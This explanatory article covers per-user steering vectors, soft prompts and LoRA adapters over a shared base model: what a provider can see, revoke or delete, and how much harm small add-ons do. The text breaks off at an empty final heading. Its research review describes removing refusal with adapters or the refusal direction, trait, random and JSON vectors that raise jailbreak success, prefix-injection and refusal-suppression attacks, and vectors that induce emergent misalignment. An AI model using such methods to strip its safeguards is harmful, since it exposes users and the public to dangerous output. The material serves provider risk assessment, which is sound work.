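# What a provider can control when users own private steering vectors and adapters over a shared model

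## What is a private steering vector, and who holds what?

A private steering vector is a short list of numbers that belongs to one user of a large AI model and changes how the model behaves for that user. The model stays the same for everybody, so a company can run a single copy for thousands of people and add each person's numbers to the calculation when answering their requests. With the vector added, the model may answer in a different tone, label films the way that user does, or refuse less often.

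Steering vectors, soft prompts, LoRA adapters and user codes are all add-ons, meaning small sets of numbers that a user holds and that change the behaviour of a large shared base model. The provider is the organisation that trains, hosts or releases the base model. These roles can belong to different organisations. For instance, Meta trained and released the Llama 2 models, and anyone with suitable hardware can host them.

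"Private" can mean two things here. In personalisation research it usually means that each user has a separate add-on, and in many published systems the provider trains that add-on, stores it and looks it up when the user sends a request. In a stronger sense, it means that the add-on sits on the user's own computer and the provider never sees it. What a provider can audit, revoke or forbid depends mostly on which sense applies. The add-on's mathematical form also matters, because it determines how small the file is and where in the model the add-on acts.

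### The base model and its hidden states

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run), each list has 4,096 numbers. The lists then pass through 32 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small neural network, the MLP, processes each token's list separately. Both steps add their results to the numbers already in the list. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state, and the length of the list is the model's hidden width. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

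Most of the 7 billion parameters, or weights, are entries in the matrices that do this work. An add-on changes the model's computation as it runs, without changing the stored weights. It can act on the input, on the hidden states in intermediate layers, or on the effect of the matrices.

### Four kinds of add-on

A steering vector v has the same length as the hidden state, and the server simply adds it there:

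h′ = h + αv

Here h is a token's hidden state at a chosen layer, h′ is the state passed to the rest of the model, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the behaviour the other way. The rule has changed little over the years, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a paper about choosing the layer and strength with fewer trials, still starts from it. The rule depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that traits such as flattery or formality correspond roughly to directions in the space of hidden states.

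A soft prompt works at the input. It consists of a few vectors, each as long as an entry in the token table, which the server places in front of the user's text as if they were tokens:

[p₁, …, p_L, e(x₁), …, e(xₙ)]

In this line, e(x) is the table's entry for token x, and p₁ to p_L are the soft prompt. Training finds the p's by trial and correction, and they need not match any entry in the table, so people generally can't read a soft prompt as a sentence.

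LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the effect of the weight matrices. For a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the adapter holds a thin matrix B with d rows and r columns and another, A, with r rows and k columns. The model then behaves as though the matrix were

W = W₀ + BA

r is the adapter's rank, and people keep it small. With d and k both 4,096 and a rank of 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. An adapter usually contains such a pair for many of the model's matrices.

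A user code is smaller than any of these. The provider learns a matrix V from many users' data and then fixes it. The user has only a few coefficients, c:

h′ = h + Vc

*Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla et al., 2026) gives each user eight coefficients. These can only mix the eight directions in V, whereas a steering vector can point anywhere in a 4,096-dimensional space. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) instead puts the user's numbers between two shared LoRA matrices, B and A. The change to the weights is then B·diag(z)·A, where each entry of the user's list z scales one shared direction.

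### Building a steering vector from contrasting prompts

To build a steering vector one needs pairs of examples that differ in the behaviour of interest and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, got them from multiple-choice questions. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. The researchers ran each question through the model twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour (here, accepting correction) and once with the letter of the opposite answer, and recorded the hidden state at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference over all N pairs:

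v = (1/N) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

Suppose the hidden width were 3 instead of 4,096, and three pairs of prompts gave the following hidden states (the numbers are invented).

| Pair | With the behaviour, a⁺ | With its opposite, a⁻ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 0, −1) |
| 2 | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 4, 2) | (1, 3, 4) | (0, 1, −2) |
| Average | (2, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 2) | (1, 0, −1) |

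So v = (1, 0, −1). If a later token has the hidden state (0.5, 2, 1.5), adding v at strength 2 gives (2.5, 2, −0.5), and subtracting it at the same strength gives (−1.5, 2, 3.5).

The middle number differs between pairs 2 and 3, and averaging cancels it out, which is why the method uses many pairs. An earlier method, Activation Addition, used only one pair (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026), so it kept any accidental differences in that pair. The bottom row of the table also illustrates a point from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), that subtracting one average from the other gives the same vector as averaging the differences. The vector's maker can therefore keep two running averages and discard the examples, and someone who later receives only the vector has no list of examples to inspect.

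In their experiments, Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) to make a vector. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector for accepting correction raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83 over 50 test questions, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, had much less effect. Subtracting it lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it, which should have raised the score, lowered it slightly to 0.60. Large values of α made the model's writing worse.

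The recipe also requires access to the model's hidden states. Users of an open-weight model have this access automatically, but users of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's machines, have it only if the provider returns the hidden states. The provider will therefore normally make the steering vectors for a closed model.

A personal steering vector contrasts one user with other users, instead of a behaviour with its opposite. *Fints* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran each of a user's past queries twice, once with relevant context from that user's own history and once with context from strangers' histories. The difference between the runs gave a steering vector for that interaction. *FleetPilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also kept the recorded response the same in both runs, so that only the context varied. Both systems store separate vectors for the attention step and the MLP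 step, and for a new query they combine the vectors from the most similar past queries. Each user therefore has a small dictionary of vectors. At a hidden width of 4,096 and two bytes per number, the two vectors for each interaction take 16 KB, so fifty past interactions take about 0.8 MB.

### How small the files are

The sizes below are for a 7-billion-parameter model with a hidden width of 4,096, stored at two bytes per number, as is common.

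| | Numbers | Size | Total for a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| User code | 8 | 16 bytes | 16 MB |
| Steering vector, one layer | 4,096 | about 8 KB | about 8 GB |
| Soft prompt of eight vectors | about 32,000 | about 64 KB | about 65 GB |
| LoRA adapter | 4.19 million | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |
| Base model | 7 billion | about 14 GB | about 14 GB, one shared copy |

The adapter has 4.19 million numbers because a rank of 8 requires 65,536 numbers for each of 64 matrices, two in each of the 32 layers. The base model is about 1,700 times larger than that adapter and 1.7 million times larger than the steering vector. A separate full copy of the model for each of a million users would take 14 million gigabytes, which is the practical reason add-ons exist. The user code is only 16 bytes, but it works only with shared components on the provider's side, which Sui and colleagues put at about 151 MB.

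The adapter in the table is the size of a personal adapter under OPPU ("One PEFT Per User"). PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, means training a small add-on instead of the whole model. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) introduced OPPU, which trains one adapter on each user's history and can combine it with retrieved records and a written profile. In the paper's tests, OPPU did better than earlier methods on all seven tasks of LaMP, a benchmark of personal tasks such as tagging films and writing headlines, though each user had only one kind of task.

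They also presented the personal adapter as a way for users to own their models. That seems too generous as a general claim. If only the provider stores the adapter, the user has a separate model but no control over it, and the training method doesn't determine where the file is stored.

The soft prompt in the table comes from TAP-PER, a lighter alternative to OPPU introduced in *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The provider stores one row of numbers per user. When a request arrives, the server fetches the user's row, reshapes it into eight vectors of 4,096 numbers each, adds a second set of eight vectors computed from the user's past records, and places the sum in front of the query. The row is about 130 times smaller than an OPPU adapter, yet TAP-PER was more accurate on film tagging, at 75.1% against 67.9% for the best version of OPPU.

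In TAP-PER, the personal row depends heavily on shared parts. Without a shared LoRA adapter that helps the base model respond to the prefix, accuracy on a citation task fell from 73.2% to 65.9%, not far above the 64.2% of the model with no personalisation. A user who took only the row would probably have little of value.

The row is also a minor part of what the provider stores about the user. The system caches a vector for every past record, which takes up 4.1 MB per user at 500 records, more than sixty times the size of the prefix. Deleting the prefix doesn't delete this cache. Cao and colleagues say providers should treat both as sensitive, with encryption, access control, retention limits and a way to delete them.

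### One server, many add-ons

Providers get speed out of expensive hardware by batching: the server pushes tokens from many users' requests through the model in a single pass. At first sight that requires everyone to use the same weights. LoRA avoids the problem because the sum in its formula comes apart. If x is the input to a matrix for one of user i's tokens, the output is

y = W₀x + Bᵢ(Aᵢx)

The first term uses the same matrix for every user, so the server can compute it for the whole batch at once. The second term differs from user to user, but it is small. SGLang, an open-source serving program, can apply different adapters to different requests within one batch. Its *LoRA Serving* documentation credits this to techniques from Punica and S-LoRA, two research systems for running many different adapters efficiently side by side.

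In vLLM, another major open-source serving program, users choose an adapter as they would choose a model, by putting its name in the request field that would otherwise name the base model, according to the *LoRA Adapters* documentation. The server processes the request in parallel with requests for the base model and other adapters. The server's operator can cap the adapters' rank and restrict them to particular matrices. The operator can also load and unload adapters while the server is running, though the documentation warns against using that feature in production outside an isolated and fully trusted environment.

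Steering vectors came to vLLM later than adapters did. *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) reported that vLLM did not let operators adjust hidden states at the time, and introduced a plug-in that does. Another plug-in, *vLLM-Lens*, whose code is in a UK government repository, accepts steering vectors as part of a request. It uses the server's record of where each request's tokens begin and end in the batch to add the vector only to the tokens of the request that supplied it. Two users can therefore share one pass through the model while only one of them has a steering vector.

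Soft prompts can arrive the same way. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* documentation describes how a user sends ready-made vectors in place of some or all of the text and the server inserts them at the right position. In the serving software that NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* page documents, the front end checks the encoding and size of the vectors, then skips the step that turns text into tokens. That part of the prompt has no text, so a filter that looks for forbidden words can't check it. The feature is off by default in vLLM. According to its documentation, operators should enable it only for trusted users because vectors of the wrong shape can crash the engine.

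### Five arrangements

How much a provider can control depends on who trains the adapter, who stores it and whose machine runs the computation. With the same 8 MB adapter, a provider can have almost complete control or none.

The provider has the most control when it trains the add-on and keeps it. The user supplies examples, or lets the provider use past conversations, and can then call a personalised model. OpenAI built its fine-tuning service this way, and TAP-PER assumes the same arrangement for its table of user rows.

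Some providers train the add-on and let the user download it. The clearest example is Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*, which covered the 2025 launch, the user controls the training with simple Python calls, while Thinking Machines schedules the work and supplies the hardware. The base models are open-weight and include the very large Qwen-235B-A22B. The service trains LoRA adapters so that many customers' runs can share GPU memory. Tinker's default rank is 32, and the adapter files are tens of megabytes, according to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*.

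According to Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* page, a user can then save the adapter for further training, for use on Tinker, or for download. The saved copy stays on the company's servers until the user deletes it or it reaches any expiry time the user has set. The owner of a training run can publish the adapter so that other Tinker users can load it, and can later unpublish it. To download the adapter, the user requests signed links, which eventually expire, but this doesn't affect files already downloaded. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 502* shows how to convert the adapter into a standard format for vLLM or SGLang, and a Thinking Machines command uploads it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and adapters.

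Tinker hosts base models whose weights are public, so a user can download an adapter and run it without Tinker. An adapter fits one particular base model, so a user who downloaded an adapter for a closed model would still need the provider's machines to run it.

In a third arrangement, the user makes or obtains the add-on elsewhere and sends it with each request. *vLLM-Lens* supports this for steering vectors, and vLLM supports it for soft prompts. The provider receives the add-on's numbers but not the examples used to produce them.

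The user can also keep the add-on on their own machine and call the provider only for the base layers. For a LoRA adapter, the provider's machine computes W₀x, and the user's machine computes B(Ax) and adds the two results. Symbiosis, a research system, divides the work in roughly this way. Keeping the adapter private like this adds network traffic, because the two machines have to exchange hidden states at every adapted matrix.

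Finally, the user can download an open-weight base model and run everything locally. The provider's part then ended when it released the weights.

The table below shows what the provider can do in each case. "See" means that the data passes through or is stored on the provider's machines, not necessarily that the provider inspects it. For example, one vLLM setting lets a server mix two adapter file layouts, and the server accepts the caller's statement of which layout a file has without checking. If the statement is wrong, the model silently produces garbage.

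Deleting an adapter also may not stop its use immediately. In the default mode of the serving software documented on AMD's *LoRA Adapters* page, removing an adapter erases it from disk, but a running server keeps it in memory until someone restarts the server.

| Arrangement | What the provider can see | What it can stop | What it can delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider trains and keeps the add-on | The training examples, the add-on's numbers, every prompt and answer | Training, loading the add-on, any single request, the whole account | Every copy of the add-on, and the stored history behind it |
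| Provider trains it, user may download it | The training examples and the numbers; prompts and answers only while the add-on runs on the provider's machines | Training, hosting and further downloads; use elsewhere only if the base weights are not public | Its own copy, not the user's |
| User sends it with each request | The numbers on arrival, any text in the prompt, the answer; not how the user made the add-on | Any request, or this kind of input altogether | Copies left on its servers, not the user's original |
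| User runs it at home and calls the provider for the base layers | Hidden states passing through the base layers, with their timing and volume; not the add-on | Access to the base layers, which ends all use if the base weights are not public | Nothing of the add-on |
| User runs everything on open weights | Nothing, unless the user publishes the add-on | Nothing by technical means; licence terms and takedown requests remain | Nothing on the user's machine |

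An add-on can easily move down this table. Someone can train an adapter on Tinker, download it and run it on a rented GPU within a day, and Thinking Machines would see only the training and the download. Moving back up depends on the user. A provider can offer to host an adapter it did not train. If the user accepts, the provider would see every prompt and answer that goes through the hosted copy, but it could not tell whether the user had kept another copy.

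## How much harm can such a small add-on do?

When an add-on runs where the provider can't see it, the provider also can't see what it makes the base model do. How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Researchers have shown many times that small add-ons can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. An add-on might also change the model's character, so that it deceives or endangers people who asked for nothing harmful, but the evidence for this is more mixed. There is little sign that a few kilobytes can give a model knowledge or skills it lacks.

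### Early results on refusal

Chat models refuse harmful requests largely because their developers train them to, after the main training. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid that training with LoRA adapters, using one GPU and less than $200. The 70-billion-parameter model then refused only about 1% of harmful instructions on two refusal benchmarks, and it kept its general abilities as measured by two other tests.

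The cost of removing a model's safety training soon fell. *Badllama 3* (2024) used standard methods to remove it from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in five minutes for under 50 cents, and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. The resulting adapter is smaller than 100 MB, and anyone can attach it to their own copy of the model.

People can also weaken a model's safety training without meaning to. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that a few harmful training examples could break it, and that ordinary, harmless data could weaken it too. Xiong, He and colleagues cite that result in *Steering Externalities* (2026) as a precedent for their findings on steering vectors.

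An adapter can do more damage to a model's safety than full fine-tuning, even though it trains far fewer numbers. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found this in LLaVA, a family of models that take images as well as text. With identical training data, the versions trained with LoRA, a type of adapter, gave unsafe answers more often than the fully fine-tuned versions, although they were about equally helpful. The data contained some harmful samples, and once the researchers removed them, the two versions performed similarly. The researchers explain this by saying that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples, including bad ones.

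The most compact result came from Arditi and colleagues in 2024, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The recipe resembles the one for steering vectors. It takes a model's average hidden state on harmful requests and subtracts its average hidden state on harmless ones:

r = mean h(harmful) − mean h(harmless)

Adding the refusal direction r to the hidden state makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing the part of the hidden state along r makes it comply with harmful ones. At a hidden width of 4,096, r takes up 8 KB, about a ten-thousandth of the size of the *Badllama 3* adapter. According to later work, refusal involves several directions, but removing one is enough to remove much of the refusal.

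### Steering vectors for ordinary traits

Most people who make a steering vector want a friendlier or more cautious assistant and aren't trying to change what it refuses. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested how such vectors affect safety. They used Panickssery and colleagues' contrasting multiple-choice questions to build vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness, hallucination and self-awareness. They applied the vectors to six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5.

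The harmful requests were the 100 in JailbreakBench, so one percentage point is about one answer. The researchers sent each request in three ways: as written, with an instruction to begin the answer with an agreeable sentence ("prefix injection"), and with rules that forbid apologies and other typical refusal language ("refusal suppression"). Both attacks are simple templates from 2023. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers.

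Steering raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. The direction of the change was hard to predict from a trait's name. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made the models less safe, as one might guess. But a vector for coordinating with other AIs made them safer. So did one for opposing LGBTQ rights, though it also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

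In the paper's most striking case, Qwen 14B gave unsafe answers to 4% of the requests without steering, 42% with the self-awareness vector, and 80% with that vector and a simple attack. The 38-point rise from steering alone is far from typical. Without an attack, steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 points, and the average change for Qwen 14B over all traits and strengths was 3.3 points. With a prefix injection attack, the average was 20.6 points. An ordinary trait vector seems to do harm mainly by making a model more vulnerable to attacks.

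General damage to the model doesn't explain this result for Qwen 14B. When Li and colleagues tested it with three of the vectors, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, moved by at most 3.2 points, and its score on a trivia test didn't change. MMLU scores moved more for two of the smaller models, by up to 12.3 points for Qwen 7B and up to 8.5 for Llama 2 7B.

Reversing the sign of a vector roughly reversed its effect on safety. Vectors that protected a model at a strength of +1.5 tended to make it less safe at −1.5. Users who set the strength of their own vectors also choose the sign, so a provider that tests a vector in only one direction knows little about how it will behave in use, unless its server fixes the strength.

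### Why a sycophancy vector affects refusals

Li and colleagues explain these results by geometry. A trait vector usually points slightly toward or slightly away from the refusal direction, so adding it also adds or removes a little refusal. They measured the overlap with the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (|v| |r|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For each trait vector, the researchers also calculated how fast the attack success rate (ASR) rose with steering strength:

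slope = (ASR at +1.5 − ASR at −1.5) / 3

They then fitted a straight line for each model to predict the slope from the cosine. The table shows the line's coefficient for each model and type of prompt, with R² in brackets. R² is the share of the variation between vectors that the cosine accounts for.

| Model | No attack | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | −22.46 (0.66) | 1.46 (0.02) | −31.92 (0.88) |
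| Llama 2 7B | −17.60 (0.90) | −36.52 (0.87) | −53.83 (0.94) |
| Gemma 7B | −51.82 (0.85) | −82.12 (0.87) | −39.45 (0.64) |
| Qwen 7B | −26.90 (0.92) | −125.19 (0.85) | −66.31 (0.88) |
| Qwen 14B | −20.09 (0.61) | −180.71 (0.91) | −153.96 (0.98) |
| Qwen 32B | −29.38 (0.84) | −193.40 (0.88) | −241.55 (0.91) |

Under prefix injection, the cosine accounts for at least 85% of the variation in every model larger than 3B, but almost none of it in Qwen 3B.

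Suppose a user's vector has a cosine of −0.1 with the refusal direction of Qwen 14B, so that it points very slightly away from refusal. Under prefix injection the line predicts a slope that is

(−180.71) × (−0.1) ≈ 18

percentage points per unit of strength higher than for a vector at right angles to the refusal direction. At a strength of 1.5, the highest that the researchers tested, the difference would be about 27 points. With no attack in the prompt, the same vector would add only about 2 points per unit.

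The paper must measure success rates in percentage points. If they were fractions between 0 and 1, no slope could exceed one third, and a coefficient of −180 would make no sense. In percentage points, the slope must lie between −33 and +33, so the line for Qwen 14B can only hold over a range of cosines about 0.37 wide. Small overlaps with refusal therefore decide whether a vector is safe, and a vector that looks almost unrelated to refusal can still affect safety.

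The coefficients under attack also tend to increase with model size. If that trend continues, today's much larger models would be more sensitive to a given overlap than any model in the table, but six models with nine vectors each are too few to extrapolate far.

Correlation across nine vectors doesn't prove that the overlap causes the harm, so Li and colleagues removed the overlap by subtracting each vector's component along the refusal direction, then reran the tests. The average change in attack success rate shrank by only about 15 to 25% for most of the models. For Qwen 14B under prefix injection, it fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

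That result is surprising given an R² of 0.91. If the overlap predicts nearly all of the differences between vectors, removing it should eliminate more of the effect. The researchers suggest that refusal occupies more than one direction, or that later layers of the model rebuild what was removed. The cosine might also reflect something broader that these nine vectors share, such as a general push toward agreeing with the user. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports some support for a simple geometric picture. Its search found a single direction whose removal from a steering vector restored the model's safety and left the intended effect almost intact.

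### Formatting vectors and random vectors

Xiong and colleagues tested vectors with even more innocent purposes. To reduce unnecessary refusals, they made one vector from 100 harmless instructions, using part of CAST, a method for steering only under chosen conditions. They made another from 400 requests for answers in JSON, a structured format that software can read. Then they sent three chat models 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, with no added attack.

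The first vector cut Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero, but raised its unsafe answers from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, and its unsafe answers from 0% to 11.5%. An automated attack on Llama 2 succeeded 77% of the time without a vector, 95% with the first vector and 89% with the JSON vector.

Xiong and colleagues trace much of this to the first few words of the answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A model that has begun with "I'm sorry" will usually continue to refuse, while one that has begun with "Sure" or an opening bracket will usually carry on with the task. They compared next-token probabilities with and without steering and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. A vector can therefore weaken refusals just by changing how answers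 tend to begin, even if its maker only meant it to produce brackets.

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 random directions and added each to the middle layer of several models while asking the 100 JailbreakBench questions, none of which got an unsafe answer without steering. A randomly chosen vector and question produced an unsafe answer 4.6% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5 7B, at strengths that hardly affected general ability. On Falcon3 7B, the rate was 5.7% for random vectors and 63.4% for a vector that the researchers built to cause harm.

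They also tested 1,000 vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into features that tend to match recognisable concepts. These vectors had names such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options". On average they produced unsafe answers 4.6% of the time, the same as random vectors, but 817 of the 1,000 got an unsafe answer to at least one question. The worst vector got unsafe answers to 35 of the 100 questions. The 4.6% average is less reassuring when thousands of users bring their own vectors than when the provider chooses a single one, because a user with one harmful request can keep trying vectors.

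These results seem to conflict with the geometric account. Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 most harmful features with the refusal direction and found an average cosine of 0.027, which they take as evidence against a simple overlap. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative, so the harmful features were hardly closer to the refusal direction than random ones would be. The small overlap was also positive, which should have made the model slightly safer if Li and colleagues' account is right.

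Both findings may be right, because the experiments pushed the models in different ways. Korznikov and colleagues used vectors about three quarters as long as the model's average hidden state, which is a large displacement in any direction. Li and colleagues used trait vectors at no more than 1.5 times their natural length. A modest push may do harm mainly when it points away from refusal, while a large one can disrupt refusal in any direction. Neither paper tests this. If it is right, a provider could take reassurance from a low overlap with the refusal direction only for vectors that it also keeps short.

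### Soft prompts

The experiments above measured steering vectors and adapters, not soft prompts. A soft prompt's vectors can be copies of ordinary token embeddings, so a soft prompt of eight vectors can do anything that eight tokens of text can do. A soft prompt with as many vectors as the prefix-injection instruction has tokens could reproduce that attack exactly.

This sets a minimum. A soft prompt's vectors don't have to match any word, so it can probably do more than text of the same length, but the argument doesn't show how much more. A soft prompt has to work through the same layers as any other input, so it can't act directly on the middle layers, where Korznikov and colleagues found steering most effective. A cautious provider would treat a soft prompt as a jailbreak attempt of the same length that its text filters can't read.

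### Changing the model's character

Narrow training can make a model give harmful answers, such as dangerous medical advice, to people who asked innocent questions. This differs from failing to refuse a question about bomb-making, because the user did nothing to invite the harm. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a chat model on answers containing insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

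Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether steering vectors can have the same effect. They trained a LoRA adapter on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then ran the original and adapted models on the same 6,000 programming requests and averaged the differences between their hidden states to get one vector per layer. They added the vectors for two to four layers to the original model. For Qwen3.5 27B, the added vectors contained 20,480 numbers, or about 41 KB.

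They tested the steered models on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. An answer counted only if one judge found it harmful and another found it coherent, so gibberish didn't raise the score. These are the rates on the 313 StrongREJECT requests:

| Model | Original | With insecure-code adapter | With insecure-code vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
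| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Every steered model had a higher rate on HEx-PHI, from 15.3% for Gemma to 62.0% for Qwen2.5 Coder, even though only answers with the maximum harm score counted there. Vectors made the same way from bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice also raised the rates for Qwen3.5 27B.

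With vectors made from secure code, Qwen3.5 27B gave no answers that counted as harmful on either test, and all but one of its 613 answers were coherent. The effect therefore depended on what the vector came from, and steering at that strength was not enough to cause it. But with the adapter trained on the same secure code, the model gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the StrongREJECT requests and 15.0% of the HEx-PHI ones. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding about harmless training data. It also means that finding no harmful answers with a vector doesn't show that the adapter it came from is safe.

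Cao and colleagues conclude that the vectors are generally more harmful than the adapters. The gap is large enough to be credible for Llama and Qwen2.5 Coder. For Qwen3.5 27B it is 3.5 points, and the paper elsewhere gives 33.5% instead of 23.3% for what look like the same vectors, layers and strength, so differences of a few points are probably noise. Greater strength didn't always mean more harm. In a separate test with vectors in the first 16 layers, the rate peaked at 37.4% at a strength of 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, where only four of the 313 answers were coherent.

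More seriously, the study may not have measured a change of character. Both test sets consist of requests that a safe model should refuse, so a model that had only stopped refusing would also score badly. Cao and colleagues note that emergent misalignment differs from an ordinary jailbreak because a misaligned model may still refuse direct harmful requests but misbehave on open-ended questions. Their results show that a vector derived from bad code weakens refusals on many subjects. They cite a 2025 result by Dunefsky and Cohan that is closer to the original idea. In that work, vectors that steered a model toward vulnerable code also produced harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

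Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured character more directly. They made steering vectors for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100 on how well they showed the behaviour. For comparison, they also told the same model in words how to behave.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
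| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception and power-seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

On average, the vectors for misaligned behaviour beat a plain instruction by less than two points, so most of that behaviour was already available to anyone who could write a prompt. Bas and Novak call the result alarming, and some individual traits support them. The vector for hallucination, or making things up, scored more than 60 points above prompting. The vectors also made the answers much less coherent, with an average score of 49 out of 100 compared with about 88 for prompting, and the answers often drifted away from the question. Some of this loss may come from testing a wide range of strengths, since quality fell steadily as strength rose.

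A steering vector can therefore shift a model's disposition, but strong shifts tend to be easy to notice. A mild vector that makes a model slightly more flattering or slightly less truthful, with no loss of fluency, is more worrying for a provider. Scores averaged over a wide range of strengths reveal little about the effects of such a vector. None of these tests cover backdoors, which have no visible effect until the trigger appears.

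### Adding knowledge or skill

Llama 3.1 8B scored 89 when Bas and Novak asked it in words to imitate public figures such as Marie Curie, so it has enough information about them to do so. It scored only 51 when they used steering vectors instead. They conclude that a vector can change how a model speaks but can't supply the facts behind an identity. If a vector has trouble calling up facts that the model already has, it is unlikely to add facts that the model never learned. Bas and Novak tested one layer of one small model, though, and steering several layers might do better.

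Training can do more than averaging, even with fewer numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank LoRA until almost nothing was left to train. An ordinary LoRA adapter learns both of its thin matrices. Their version, TinyLoRA, takes its matrices from the base model's own weights and leaves them fixed:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of the original matrix W, and the P's are small, fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the v's, which many layers can share. A user code has a similar design.

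Training just 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes at two bytes each, raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, from 76% to 91%. Across six maths tests, some of them much harder, training the same number of parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%.

Twenty-six bytes can't hold a method for solving maths problems, so the ability must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model had the knowledge and that training changed its style, perhaps by encouraging longer answers. Their baseline scores support this view. Without this training, the same model scores 76% on GSM8K in one set-up and 88% in another, so part of the 15-point gain may reflect how the model presents its answers. Llama models also needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen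 models for the same result, and the researchers note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training.

The type of training also mattered. The 91% came from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem several times and learns only whether each answer was right. When the researchers trained the same 13 numbers to copy worked solutions, the score reached only 83%, and copying needed 100 to 1,000 times as many numbers to match reinforcement learning. Their explanation is that a worked solution contains a lot of detail, most of it irrelevant, and the add-on needs room to absorb it all. A right-or-wrong signal carries very little information, so a tiny add-on can hold what matters.

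For a provider, this makes file size a poor measure of risk. Limiting user codes to a few bytes would not by itself stop a user from bringing out an ability that the base model already has but rarely shows. Morris and colleagues worked only on maths and did not test refusals or harmful tasks, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to those cases. They also found that larger models needed fewer trained numbers to approach the results of full training. If that holds generally, limits on file size will protect less as base models grow.

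An add-on probably has to be larger to teach a model new material. In these experiments, learning from worked examples went best with at least a million trained numbers. The 8.4 MB adapter described earlier has more than four million, so an ordinary LoRA adapter is large enough to learn from a set of documents or demonstrations, but a steering vector of 4,096 numbers probably isn't. None of the studies here tested whether an adapter could give a model dangerous knowledge it lacked, and the maths problems may be a poor guide because the model could already solve most of them.

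The harm from the smallest add-ons therefore depends mostly on the base model. If the model has learned something dangerous and only its refusals keep that from users, an 8 KB add-on may be enough to expose it. If the provider left the material out of the training data, a user would have to supply it, probably with an adapter of several megabytes.

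## Can a provider tell what an add-on does before serving it?

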